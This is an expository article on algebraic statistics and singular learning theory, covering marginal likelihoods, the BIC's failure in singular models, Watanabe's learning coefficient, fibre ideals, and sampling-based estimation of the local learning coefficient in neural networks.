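# Algebraic Statistics and Singular Learning Theory in the Study of Neural Networks

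## Statistical models as polynomial equations

Algebraic statistics uses polynomial algebra and algebraic geometry to study statistical models, experimental designs and inference. It developed in the 1990s alongside fast computer algebra software, once statisticians saw that many familiar objects are solution sets of polynomial equations. Examples include the list of runs in a factorial experiment and the hypothesis that two traits are independent. Sumio Watanabe developed a related subject, singular learning theory (SLT), with a breakthrough in 2001. It describes how Bayesian learning behaves on large samples in models where the textbook theory fails. Neural networks are models of this kind, and researchers at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, use SLT to study how networks change during training.

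### Likelihood, free energy and the BIC

A parametric model is a family of probability distributions p(x|ω), one for each value of a parameter vector ω with d coordinates. A coin of unknown bias is about the simplest case: ω is the probability of heads and d = 1. Given n independent observations, the likelihood of ω is the product of the probabilities p(xᵢ|ω). A Bayesian also starts from a prior φ(ω), a distribution over parameters that expresses what was plausible before the data came in. Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior. The rescaling constant is the marginal likelihood,

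Zₙ = ∫ p(x₁|ω) ⋯ p(xₙ|ω) φ(ω) dω,

which is the probability of the data under the model as a whole, averaged over the prior. Minus its logarithm is the free energy, Fₙ = −log Zₙ. If several models start out equally probable, Bayesian model selection means taking the one with the lowest free energy.

Averaging the likelihood over a model's parameters, instead of maximizing it, can change which model is selected. *Algebraic Methods for Evaluating Integrals in Bayesian Statistics* (Lin, 2011) compares a fair coin with a coin whose probability of heads, ω, is unknown, using a sequence of 100 tosses with 53 heads. The fair coin gives this sequence probability 7.89 × 10⁻³¹, and the best-fitting biased coin, with ω = 0.53, gives it 9.45 × 10⁻³¹. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the biased coin, and it never favors the fair coin on any data, because the larger model contains the smaller. But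 under a uniform prior on ω, the marginal likelihood of the biased coin is only 1.17 × 10⁻³¹, because most values of ω fit badly. The free energy, which is the negative log of the marginal likelihood, is 71.2 for the biased coin and 69.3 for the fair coin, so this criterion selects the fair coin.

Few marginal likelihoods have a closed form. Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, supplied the standard approximation, the Bayesian information criterion or BIC:

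Fₙ ≈ −log(maximum likelihood) + (d/2) log n.

The prior does not enter these leading terms, and under the right conditions the error stays bounded as n grows. To see where the d/2 comes from, write f(ω) for the average of −log p(xᵢ|ω), so that the integrand becomes e^(−n f(ω)) φ(ω). For large n only the neighbourhood of the minimum ω* contributes. Suppose f has the shape of a bowl there, with a positive definite matrix H of second derivatives. Replacing f by its quadratic approximation turns the integral into a Gaussian one, with value

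e^(−n f(ω*)) · φ(ω*) · (2π/n)^(d/2) / √(det H).

Each parameter contributes a factor of 1/√n, which is roughly the width of the range of values that still fit the data. The negative logarithm of this factor is ½ log n. For Lin's biased coin, the BIC gives 71.4, close to the exact value of 71.2.

Everything here depends on the bowl. Its large-sample shape comes from the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution q and the model's distribution at ω,

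K(ω) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x|ω) ),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. K is zero exactly when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The Fisher information matrix at a parameter ω₀ is the matrix of second derivatives of K at ω₀, on the assumption that ω₀ is the truth. For the biased coin it is the single number 1/(ω(1−ω)), which is never zero.

A model is identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions. Lin calls a model regular if it is identifiable and its Fisher matrix is positive definite at every parameter, and singular otherwise. An identifiable model can still be singular. For example, a coin with P(heads) = ½ + ω³ is identifiable, but its Fisher information is zero at ω = 0.

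### Designs as solution sets

Algebra entered through experimental design, where identifiability was also the question. A design is a list of settings at which an experimenter takes measurements. With two factors x and y, each at levels −1 and +1, the full design has four points, which are exactly the solutions of x² = 1 and y² = 1. In *Generalised confounding with Grobner bases*, Pistone and Wynn (1996) proposed treating every design as a variety, the set of points that solve some system of polynomial equations.

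Every variety has a corresponding ideal. The ideal generated by polynomials f₁, …, fₘ is the set of all combinations g₁f₁ + … + gₘfₘ, where the g's are any polynomials. Every member of the ideal is zero at every solution of the equations f₁ = 0, …, fₘ = 0. Maruri-Aguilar and Wynn (2012) point out in *The algebraic method in experimental design* that a polynomial can also be zero at every solution without belonging to the ideal. For example, x = 0 and x² = 0 have the same solution, but x is not a polynomial multiple of x², so it is not in the ideal generated by x². An ideal can therefore hold more information than its solution set. The correspondence is exact for the two-level designs discussed here.

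Now suppose that four runs cost too much and the experimenter keeps only those with xy = 1. Two points remain, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The identity

x(xy − 1) − y(x² − 1) = y − x

puts y − x in the ideal of the smaller design, so y = x on every run. In a regression with mean response θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂y, the measurements then depend only on θ₀ and the sum θ₁ + θ₂. No quantity of data from this design will separate the two effects. Statisticians call such effects confounded, or aliased.

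This is easy to see in a two-run design without algebra, but algebra helps with larger designs. *Design and analysis of fractional factorial experiments* (Aoki and Takemura, 2010) gives the general rule for two-level factors: two effects are confounded exactly when their difference (or their sum, if they have opposite signs) lies in the design ideal. A computer can check this using a Gröbner basis, a generating set for the ideal that guarantees a unique remainder when a polynomial is divided by it. The remainder is zero only if the polynomial is in the ideal. In the paper's example of seven factors in eight runs, x₁x₂ + x₃ lies in the ideal, so the effect of the third factor is confounded with the interaction of the first two.

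The terms that can appear in a remainder also form a model that the design can estimate, with as many terms as there are distinct runs. For the half fraction above, these terms are 1 and x. For the seven-factor design, they depend on how one orders the terms before dividing. One ordering gives a constant and all seven main effects, while another gives a constant, three main effects and every interaction among those three. The method works for any list of points, whereas the older theory worked best on fractions defined by product equations such as xy = 1.

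*Algebraic Statistics* by Pistone, Riccomagno and Wynn, the book that gave the field its name, extended the approach from designs to probability. *Gröbner bases and factorisation in discrete probability and Bayes* (Pistone, Riccomagno and Wynn, 2001) gives a short example. A random variable Z with values 0, 1 and 2 satisfies z(z−1)(z−2) = 0, so z³ = 3z² − 2z. Taking averages of both sides shows that the first two moments of Z determine the third, whatever the probabilities are, so moments are aliased here in the same way as effects were before.

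### Tables with the same margins

Gibilisco, Riccomagno and colleagues (2010), in *Algebraic and geometric methods in statistics*, name two basic references for the field: Pistone and Wynn's paper, and Diaconis and Sturmfels (1998), in *Algebraic Algorithms for Sampling from Conditional Distributions*. In the latter the unknowns are probabilities. Take two yes-or-no traits and let p₁₁, p₁₂, p₂₁ and p₂₂ be the probabilities of the four combinations. The traits are independent when each pᵢⱼ is a row probability times a column probability, and for four probabilities that sum to one this is the same as the single equation

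p₁₁p₂₂ = p₁₂p₂₁.

So the independence model is a variety inside the space of all distributions on four outcomes.

Diaconis and Sturmfels wanted a test that does not rely on large-sample approximations. The test compares the observed table of counts with random tables that have the same row and column totals. A random walk generates these tables. At each step, it picks two rows and two columns, adds 1 to the two cells on one diagonal and subtracts 1 from the two on the other, which leaves the totals unchanged. If a count would become negative, the walk stays at the current table and tries again. An extra accept-or-reject step gives each table its correct probability.

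A table of counts can be written as a monomial with the counts as exponents. The move then becomes p₁₁p₂₂ − p₁₂p₂₁, the polynomial in the independence equation. For a broad class of models for discrete data, they proved that a set of moves connects all tables with the same totals, whatever those totals are, if and only if the corresponding polynomials generate the model's ideal. Such a set is called a Markov basis.

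Their opening example is a table of birth month against death month for 82 descendants of Queen Victoria, collected to test the popular idea that the two are linked. Because the table has 144 cells for only 82 people, the usual chi-square approximation may be unreliable. It gives a probability of 0.378 for a statistic as low as the observed one, or lower, while a random walk of a million steps gives 0.321. Neither figure is evidence of an association.

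For two-way tables, the moves are easy to guess, and there are other ways to sample. Guessing already fails for a 3×3×3 table with all the line sums fixed. The 27 obvious moves don't connect all the tables with those sums, and the algebra supplied another 54, which are more complicated. The technique is still in use, and *Markov bases* (2023), a review of its first 25 years, lists networks and relational data as typical applications.

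### Hidden variables

Within a decade the field had enough material for a week of teaching at the Oberwolfach mathematics institute in Germany. Drton, Sturmfels and Sullivant (2008) wrote up the thirteen lectures as *Lectures on Algebraic Statistics*. The first four chapters cover Markov bases, maximum likelihood, conditional independence and graphical models, and hidden variables. The fifth covers marginal likelihoods (Bayesian integrals), both their exact values for small samples and their behaviour as the sample size n grows.

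Those last two chapters are closely related. The chapter *Hidden Variables* describes how a smooth model of observed and unobserved quantities can develop singularities when one sums over the unobserved ones, in which case standard large-sample theory usually does not apply. Lin, who attended the seminar, gives an example small enough to work by hand.

Someone flips a coin with a blue side and a red side, out of sight. If it lands blue, which happens with probability t, they toss a fair coin. If it lands red, they toss a coin with probability ω of heads. Only the second toss is visible, so

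P(heads) = t/2 + (1−t)ω = ½ + (1−t)(ω − ½).

Suppose the true probability of heads is ½. The parameters that give this probability are the solutions of (1−t)(ω − ½) = 0. These solutions also form a variety, but in the space of parameters. The equation holds for every t when ω = ½, because both coins are then fair, and for every ω when t = 1, because the second coin is then never tossed. In the square of possible values of t and ω, the solutions form two line segments that meet at (t, ω) = (1, ½).

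The divergence from the fair coin is K = −½ log(1 − 4(1−t)²(ω − ½)²), which near either line is approximately 2(1−t)²(ω − ½)². Taking second derivatives at a point on the line ω = ½ gives the Fisher matrix, with t first and ω second:

( 0  0 )
( 0  4(1−t)² )

(Lin's thesis prints 8(1−t)² for the last entry; direct calculation gives 4.) The determinant is zero for every t, so the formula behind the BIC, which has √(det H) in the denominator, would require division by zero. The bowl has become a valley with a level floor. More data make the valley narrower but not shorter, so the range of t that fits does not shrink like 1/√n, and t does not contribute the ½ log n that the BIC assigns to each parameter.

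We can calculate how much this matters in practice for the same 100 tosses. If t and ω are both uniform, then δ = P(heads) − ½ has density −log(2|δ|), and the double integral for the marginal likelihood reduces to a single integral.

| Model | Parameters | Free energy by the BIC | Exact free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| Biased coin | 1 | 71.4 | 71.2 |
| Hidden coin | 2 | 73.7 | 70.2 |

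The BIC ranks the hidden coin last, but the hidden coin's marginal likelihood is about 2.8 times that of the biased coin, even though it has one more parameter and describes exactly the same set of distributions. Its marginal likelihood is higher because uniform t and ω favour values of P(heads) near ½, and they do so because a large part of the square lies close to the two lines. The error of the BIC on this model keeps growing with n, so the problem is not limited to small samples.

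Redundant parameters alone cause little difficulty. In the half-fraction design, one can replace θ₁ and θ₂ with their sum, leaving one parameter fewer. The same approach works for the hidden coin if the true P(heads) is, say, 0.6, because the true parameters then form a smooth curve. Near any point on the curve, one coordinate can run along it, where the distribution does not change, and the other across it, where K grows quadratically. This is impossible at the crossing point for the fair coin. The whole Fisher matrix is zero there, K starts with fourth-order terms, and no smooth change of coordinates can make K grow quadratically in any direction.

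Drton and Plummer (2013) state in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* that the BIC expansion is generally false in singular models. Such models are common. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) names latent-variable models as their main source and lists mixture models, reduced-rank regression and neural networks among the examples.

Repairing the BIC requires more than knowing the equations of the true parameters. Lin explains that maximum likelihood leads to the set of points where a derivative vanishes, the kind of problem earlier algebraic statisticians had tools for. The marginal likelihood depends on how the function behaves in a small neighbourhood of that set, and Lin calls the methods for studying it "fundamentally different" from the earlier ones. These methods are Watanabe's, and they replace d/2 with the learning coefficient, which measures how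 quickly the volume of nearly true parameters shrinks.

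## Watanabe's learning coefficient and its exact calculation

Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all parameters with K(ω) ≤ ε, that is, of those whose distributions lie within ε of the true one. In a regular model with d parameters these form a rough ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2). Singular models obey a more general law. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

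for some constant C. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The whole number m, which lies between 1 and d, is its multiplicity.

For the hidden coin with a true P(heads) of ½, put a = 1 − t and b = ω − ½. Then K ≈ 2a²b², and the parameters with K ≤ ε fill a strip around the two lines a = 0 and b = 0. Under uniform priors the strip has probability

V(ε) = √(2ε) · (1 + ½ log(1/(2ε))),

so λ = ½ and m = 2. For the one-parameter biased coin the probability is only √(2ε). At ε = 0.005 the hidden coin has 33% of its parameters within range and the biased coin 10%. At ε = 0.00005 the figures are 5.6% and 1%, so the ratio between the models keeps growing, though slowly.

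The volume fixes the size of the free energy. Suppose for a moment that the data match their expected behaviour exactly, so that the marginal likelihood, divided by the likelihood of the truth, is

Z(n) = ∫ e^(−nK(ω)) φ(ω) dω.

Parameters with K far above 1/n contribute almost nothing, and those with K below 1/n contribute at nearly full weight. So Z(n) is about a constant times V(1/n), and −log Z(n) is about λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant. When λ = d/2 and m = 1, this is the BIC's penalty.

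### The zeta function and resolution of singularities

For most models nobody can work out V(ε) directly. Watanabe's book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) gets λ and m from the zeta function of the model,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(ω)^z φ(ω) dω.

The integral converges when z is positive. When z is negative, K^z tends to infinity near the true parameters, and the volume law determines how negative z can be before the integral diverges. If K has density t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1) for t between 0 and 1, then integrating t^z against this density gives (m−1)!/(z+λ)^m. This expression is defined for every complex z except −λ, where it has a pole of order m. In general, ζ extends to the whole complex plane except for isolated poles, all of which are negative rational numbers. The largest pole is −λ, and its order is m. For the hidden coin, with K = 2a²b², the integral is 2^(−z)/(2z+1)²,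 which has a pole of order two at −½.

That integral was easy because K is a product of powers, so it splits into one factor for each coordinate. Hironaka proved in 1964 that one can always reach this situation by changing coordinates. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, calls this resolution theorem the foundation of SLT. For any analytic K ≥ 0 there is a map ω = g(u), defined on finitely many patches, for which

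K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d),

while the prior times the Jacobian of g equals a positive function times |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|. The exponents are non-negative integers. Each coordinate now contributes an integral of |u|^(2kz+h), which has a pole at z = −(h+1)/(2k). So λ is the smallest value of (h+1)/(2k) over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain it.

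The coin with P(heads) = ½ + ω³ has K ≈ 2ω⁶ when the true probability is ½, so k = 3, h = 0 and λ = 1/6. The regular case K = x² + y² is not a product of powers of x and y, so it needs a blow-up, a change of coordinates that replaces a point by the directions through it. Setting x = u and y = uv gives K = u²(1 + v²), with Jacobian |u|. The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it does not affect the exponents. This gives k = 1, h = 1 and λ = 1, which equals d/2, as expected in a regular case. Harder functions need many blow-ups in succession.

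### The free energy theorem

Real data fluctuate around K. Watanabe's theorem is that the fluctuations change only the bounded term:

Fₙ = nLₙ(ω₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + Oₚ(1).

Here ω₀ is any true parameter, Lₙ(ω₀) is the average of −log p(xᵢ|ω₀) over the data, and Oₚ(1) is a random quantity that stays bounded in probability as n grows.

Resolution also explains why the fluctuations are harmless. Lin points out that dividing them by √K, the natural way to standardise them, fails exactly at the true parameters, where K is zero. The new coordinates remove this difficulty. In *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem*, Watanabe (2009) writes the log-likelihood ratio summed over the data as n u^(2k) − √n u^k ξₙ(u). Here u^k is a product of powers of the coordinates, and ξₙ converges to a Gaussian process. The parameters that matter have n u^(2k) of order one, so the random term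 is also of order one.

For the hidden coin at n = 1000, the penalty λ log n − (m−1) log log n is 3.45 − 1.93, or about 1.5. The BIC penalty is 6.9. If the sample has exactly 500 heads, direct integration gives the hidden coin a free energy 1.8 higher than the fair coin's. Most of the difference between 1.5 and this exact value comes from the bounded term that the formula omits.

The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that the parameters lie in a compact set. The log-likelihood must be analytic in the parameters (it has a convergent power series around each point), and the prior must be a smooth positive function, possibly multiplied by an analytic function that may vanish. The regression paper also requires the true function to lie in the model. The 2024 review replaces this last condition with a weaker one, relatively finite variance, which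 requires the mean square of log(p(x|ω₀)/p(x|ω)) to be at most a fixed multiple of its mean. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) checks all these conditions for networks whose activation functions are powers and whose outputs are observed with Gaussian noise. For these networks the log ratio has mean K and mean square K(2 + K), so it has relatively finite variance on any compact set.

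The learning coefficient also depends on the prior and on the true distribution. Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice, is zero at singularities, and Watanabe notes that λ is then at least d/2, so the reduction in the penalty disappears. If the true P(heads) is 0.6, the hidden coin still has λ = ½ but m falls to 1, which raises the penalty at n = 1000 to 3.5. The singularity at ½ also affects nearby frequencies, which matters because real frequencies almost never equal ½ exactly. Lin shows this by applying the formula for non-singular frequencies at ½ + 1/n. The factor the formula treats as constant then grows like log n, and the marginal likelihood has the same n^(−1/2) log n behaviour as at ½ itself.

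### Prediction error and the WBIC

λ also determines the leading term of the Bayesian prediction error. A Bayesian predicts the next observation by averaging p(x|ω) over the posterior, and the probability of that observation is the ratio of two successive marginal likelihoods. The expected divergence of this prediction from the truth is therefore the expected increase in free energy from n to n + 1 observations, minus the entropy of the true distribution. The increase in λ log n is about λ/n. This calculation is not a proof, because the bounded term in the free energy might also change between n and n + 1, but Watanabe proves that when the truth lies in the model, the expected generalisation error is λ/n plus smaller terms. The multiplicity has no effect at this order. For the hidden coin the error is about 1/(2n), half the error of a regular model with two parameters.

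The training error is lower than the generalization error by 2ν/n, where ν is another constant, the singular fluctuation. One can estimate this gap from the posterior variance of log p(xᵢ|ω), without knowing λ, ν or the true distribution. This estimate leads to the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC).

A related method estimates the free energy Fₙ. It raises the likelihood to a power β, the inverse temperature, before forming the posterior. Let H(ω) be minus the log-likelihood of the data. The derivative of −log Z(β) with respect to β is the average of H under this tempered posterior, and −log Z(β) is zero at β = 0. By the mean value theorem, the average of H exactly equals Fₙ at some β* between 0 and 1. Watanabe shows that β* is close to 1/log n. The volume law shows why, since nK averages about λ/β at inverse temperature β, which is λ log n when β = 1/log n.

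The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, or WBIC, is this average of H at β = 1/log n. It differs from Fₙ by less than order log n, and computing it requires posterior samples but no algebra. For the sample of 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the hidden coin's WBIC is 2.3 higher than the fair coin's. The exact difference is 1.8, and the WBIC comes much closer to it than the BIC does.

### Fibre ideals

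To find λ exactly one still has to resolve K, and K contains logarithms even when the model's probabilities are polynomials. Lin's main contribution was to remove the logarithms. Many singular models are regular models whose parameters have been replaced by functions u₁(ω), …, u_k(ω) of new ones. The hidden coin, for example, is the biased coin with its bias replaced by a polynomial in t and ω. Let û be the true value of u. The base model is regular, so near the truth K lies between two constant multiples of

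(u₁(ω) − û₁)² + … + (u_k(ω) − û_k)².

Constant factors do not change λ or m. Replacing the functions uᵢ − ûᵢ with other generators of the same ideal does not change them either, because the two sums of squares differ only by bounded factors. The learning coefficient therefore depends only on the prior and on this ideal, which Lin named the fibre ideal. The set of true parameters alone does not determine λ. For example, the ideals generated by x and by x² both vanish only at x = 0, but the first gives K ≈ x² and λ = ½, while the second gives K ≈ x⁴ and λ = ¼.

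If monomials generate the ideal, we can find its real log canonical threshold and m from its Newton polyhedron. To construct the polyhedron, we plot the exponents of each generator as a point, add every point above and to the right of these, and take the convex hull. If the diagonal (s, s, …, s) from the origin first enters the polyhedron at s, the threshold is 1/s, and m is the dimension of the full space minus that of the smallest face containing the entry point. The hidden coin's ideal has the single generator ab, whose exponents are (1, 1). The diagonal enters at that corner, so the threshold is 1 and m = 2.

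Conventions for the threshold differ by a factor of two. For the function K, the threshold is λ. For an ideal, Lin and later algebraic statisticians define it so that it equals 2λ, which is why the ideal of ab has threshold 1 while the coin has λ = ½. The abstract of Lin's thesis equates the learning coefficient with the threshold of the fibre ideal, but the theorem in the thesis includes the factor of 2. A regular model with d parameters provides a quick test of which convention is in use, because its threshold is d under the ideal convention and d/2 under the other.

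### Singular BIC and factor analysis

Using an exact λ in a model selection criterion is circular, because λ depends on the true distribution, which is unknown. Drton and Plummer's singular BIC handles this by approximating the candidate model's marginal likelihood, assuming each submodel in turn contains the true distribution, and averaging the results, weighted by the submodels' approximate posterior probabilities. This requires a learning coefficient for every pair of a candidate model and a possible true submodel.

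*Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* supplies the table for a widely used family. Factor analysis explains the correlations among p observed variables by k unobserved factors. Each variable is a weighted sum of the factors plus independent noise, and the weights are its loadings. If r factors are enough to describe the truth, and the true covariance matrix is a generic one of that kind, then m = 1 and

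λ = [p(k+2) + r(p−k+1)] / 4.

When a one-factor model is fitted to four variables and the true distribution has no factors, the formula gives a learning coefficient of 3. The model has eight parameters, four noise variances ψᵢ and four loadings ℓᵢ, so the BIC uses 8/2 = 4.

This case can be checked by hand. The true covariance matrix is diagonal, with entries σᵢ, and the fibre ideal has ten generators: four of the form ψᵢ + ℓᵢ² − σᵢ and six products ℓᵢℓⱼ. The first four can replace the ψᵢ as coordinates, and an ideal generated by four coordinates has threshold 4. The exponents in each of the six products sum to 2, and the six exponent vectors average to (½, ½, ½, ½), so the diagonal enters the Newton polyhedron at s = ½ and the threshold is 2. Thresholds add when the ideals involve separate variables, so the total is 6, and the learning coefficient is half of that, 3.

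The model with no factors is regular and has λ = 2. An unneeded factor therefore adds log n to the penalty, but the BIC adds 2 log n and so overstates the evidence against the factor. If the true distribution has one generic factor, the formula gives λ = 4 and the BIC penalty is correct. However, the paper also finds special one-factor covariance matrices at which λ is smaller.

### The relation to algebraic statistics

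With fibre ideals and Newton polyhedra in view, it is tempting to call algebraic statistics the basis of SLT. The history is against it. Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, proved the asymptotic form of the free energy with a tool from the theory of differential equations, Sato's b-function, and used resolution of singularities to calculate λ and m. The b-function of K is the simplest polynomial b(z) for which some differential operator D satisfies

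D K^(z+1) = b(z) K^z.

For K = x₁² + x₂² + x₃², the sum of the three second derivatives of K^(z+1) is 4(z+1)(z+3/2) K^z, so b(z) = (z+1)(z+3/2). Substituting this identity into ζ(z) and integrating by parts replaces K^z with K^(z+1), whose integral converges for more negative z. Repeating the step extends ζ to the whole complex plane, and new poles can arise only from the zeros of b.

This argument does not use Gröbner bases or Markov bases, and K need not be a polynomial. SLT took its foundations directly from geometry and analysis, in results that are mostly decades older than algebraic statistics. Both fields use ideals and varieties and deal with hidden variables, which is a good reason to study them together.

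Algebraic statistics and singular learning theory later influenced each other. The *Lectures on Algebraic Statistics* treated marginal likelihoods as part of the subject. Lin credits a conversation with Watanabe in September 2008 for the idea of reducing K to a sum of squares, and a question from Mathias Drton in October 2010 for the extension from discrete to Gaussian models. Watanabe's review now lists the rule about ideals among the basic properties of λ. However, Watanabe, Aoyagi and Yamazaki had already found learning coefficients for mixtures and reduced-rank regression by working with functions rather than ideals. Algebraic statistics made such calculations easier and extended them to new models, but the theorems do not depend on it.

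### Where exact calculation stops

Newton polyhedra can give the wrong λ when the ideal is not monomial. The function (x + y)² has λ = ½, because it is the square of the coordinate x + y. But its exponents are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), so the diagonal enters the polygon at s = 1, which suggests λ = 1. Replacing y by y − x before drawing the polygon gives the right answer. In two variables, such substitutions always work in principle, but the sequence of them may be infinite.

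*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) proves that one can stop early. For a polynomial with rational coefficients, of degree d_x in x and d_y in y, its algorithm finds the exact threshold at the origin in fewer than (d_y + ½)d_x steps. K need not be a polynomial, as long as it lies between two constant multiples of one near the origin. This is the first exact method that works for every polynomial in two variables.

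They know of no method for three or more parameters that avoids resolving the singularities. The complex version of the threshold can be calculated another way, because it is minus the largest root of the b-function, which computer algebra systems can find. But the real threshold can be different. Jaudon (2026), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds and Real Log Canonical Thresholds with Signs*, gives the example x₁² + x₂² + x₃². Its complex zeros form a surface and the complex threshold is 1, but its only real zero is the origin and the real threshold is 3/2, the correct λ for three regular parameters. Both −1 and −3/2 are roots of the b-function. Saito proved in 2007 that −λ is always one of the roots, but Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no way to tell which.

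A structural argument can sometimes replace the calculation. Graziani considers power-activation networks at functions where the set of all functions the network can compute is singular. λ often does not drop at these functions, although one would expect it to. Let d be the number of parameters left after removing the network's continuous symmetries. If the derivative of the map from parameters to functions has rank d at every real parameter that gives the true function, then λ = d/2, even where several smooth sheets of the set of functions cross. If the rank falls to r < d at such a parameter inside the allowed region, and the network has no inactive or redundant neurons there, then λ is at most (d + r)/4.

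Conversely, λ can drop where the set of functions is smooth. For r ≥ 2, a network with weights a and b that computes b·a^r·x^r can produce any multiple of x^r, so its functions form a straight line. But λ is 1/(2r) when the true function is zero and ½ when it is not, so λ depends on how the parameters map to functions, which the shape of the set does not determine.

Without such an argument, the remaining option is Hironaka's procedure. The best known bound on its running time exceeds every tower of exponentials of fixed height, and it gets worse with each added parameter. So outside the special families solved by hand, a network's learning coefficient has to be estimated by sampling.

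## Estimating the learning coefficient of a trained network

The smallest singular neural network has two weights and the output y = abx, observed with Gaussian noise. If the noise has variance 1, the input has mean square 1 and the true output is always zero, then K = ½a²b². This is a constant multiple of the function that described the hidden coin, so again λ = ½ and m = 2.

### Networks with known coefficients

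Exact learning coefficients are known for few larger networks. Aoyagi and Watanabe found them for reduced-rank regression, which amounts to a linear network with one hidden layer. Aoyagi later treated deep linear networks, which multiply the input by any number of weight matrices with no nonlinear function in between. For two 2 × 2 matrices, which have eight weights in all, the BIC would use 8/2 = 4, but Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 2 when the true map is invertible and 3/2 when it is zero. The pairs of matrices that reproduce an invertible map form a four-dimensional set, while the pairs with product zero form a five-dimensional one. In both cases λ is half the number of remaining dimensions.

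Aoyagi also has results for some nonlinear networks, but only upper bounds are known for most. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives one for networks with a single hidden layer and an analytic activation function. Suppose the network has one input, one output and tanh units, and the true function is zero. To compute the bound, start with the number of hidden units and subtract 1, 3, 5 and so on, which are the powers in the series for tanh, until the remainder is smaller than the next power. Then 2λ is at most the number of powers subtracted, plus the remainder divided by the next power. With four hidden units, subtracting 1 and 3 leaves zero, so λ is at most 1, although the network has eight weights. The bound matches the known exact values for networks with one input, but the true λ can be smaller when there are more inputs.

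### The local learning coefficient

No such formula covers a trained image classifier or language model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023; published 2025) therefore proposed a quantity that can be estimated at a single set of weights. Let L(w) be the expected loss, the average of −log p(x|w) over the true distribution, and let w* be a local minimum of L. As ε shrinks, the volume of weights in a small ball around w* with loss below L(w*) + ε follows the same law as V(ε) did for the whole parameter space. The exponent of ε in that law is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ(w*). The model need not contain the true distribution. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates multiplies the volume only by bounded factors, so it leaves the LLC unchanged.

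Their estimator is a local version of the WBIC, which recovers the free energy from the average loss at inverse temperature β = 1/log n. To keep the samples near w*, they replace the prior with a Gaussian centred there, so that the weights have density proportional to

exp( −nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² ),

where Lₙ is the loss on the data and γ is the strength of the pull towards w*. The estimate is

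λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)).

To draw the samples they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting from w*, each step computes the gradient on a small batch of data and changes the weights by

(η/2) · [ −nβ∇L_batch(w) + γ(w* − w) ] + Gaussian noise of variance η,

where η is the step size. After discarding the early steps, one averages the batch losses over the rest. The cost is roughly that of ordinary training for the same number of steps.

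We can check the formula by hand. If the loss rises like |w|^k in one direction, the integral of exp(−t|w|^k) is proportional to t^(−1/k), so the average of t|w|^k is 1/k. A quadratic direction therefore adds ½ to the estimate, a quartic one ¼ and a flat one 0. With d quadratic directions, the total is d/2, the correct value. With the pull included, a quadratic direction with second derivative h adds ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ), which is close to ½ only when nβh is much larger than γ.

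For the two-weight network, the integral has a closed form if the data match their expected behaviour, γ = 1 and the sampling is perfect. The estimate is then 0.35 for n = 1,000 and 0.42 for n = 1,000,000, while the true LLC is 0.5. The error comes from the multiplicity, which the estimator does not account for, and it shrinks only like 1/log n.

### Tests against known values

Lau and colleagues tested the method on random deep linear networks at six sizes, from about 1,000 to 100 million weights, with 54 to 100 networks at each size. Their estimates followed Aoyagi's values closely over the whole range, both at the true weights and at weights found by training. They also compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses all the data at each step and corrects for numerical error. The two samplers' estimates agreed on a small nonlinear network for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

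The comparison with Aoyagi's formula is flawed because the formula gives the smallest LLC among all of a network's optimal weights, while the tests used optimal weights chosen at random, whose LLC could be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, corrected this by constructing weights whose LLC they could calculate. They tested five samplers on networks of 100,000 to 100 million parameters at the most degenerate optimal points, and on networks of up to about 10,000 parameters at more typical optimal points.

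Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was near zero, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at that step size. RMSProp-SGLD, which rescales the step for each weight by the size of its recent gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better at ranking networks by their true LLC. But the bias depended on the type of point. In the smaller networks, plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate points and was accurate elsewhere, while RMSProp-SGLD overestimated it at typical points. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates. If the type of point changes as a network trains, the resulting change in bias could look like a change in the LLC.

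Deep linear networks are also an easy case because their LLC is always half the number of dimensions in which the loss rises, as in the 2 × 2 example. In general, this is only an upper bound. A quartic direction, which adds ¼, never occurs on its own in these networks. Exact values for other models would make a harder test. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) gives some at one special set of weights and suggests testing the SGLD estimator against them.

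*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports a smaller test on a linear network that maps 100 inputs to 100 outputs through r hidden units. If the true matrix has rank r, theory gives λ = −0.5r² + 100r, half the dimension of the set of 100 × 100 matrices of rank r. The curve fitted to the estimates has the terms −0.429r² + 87.342r. Its shape is right, but these two coefficients are about 14% and 13% too small in magnitude.

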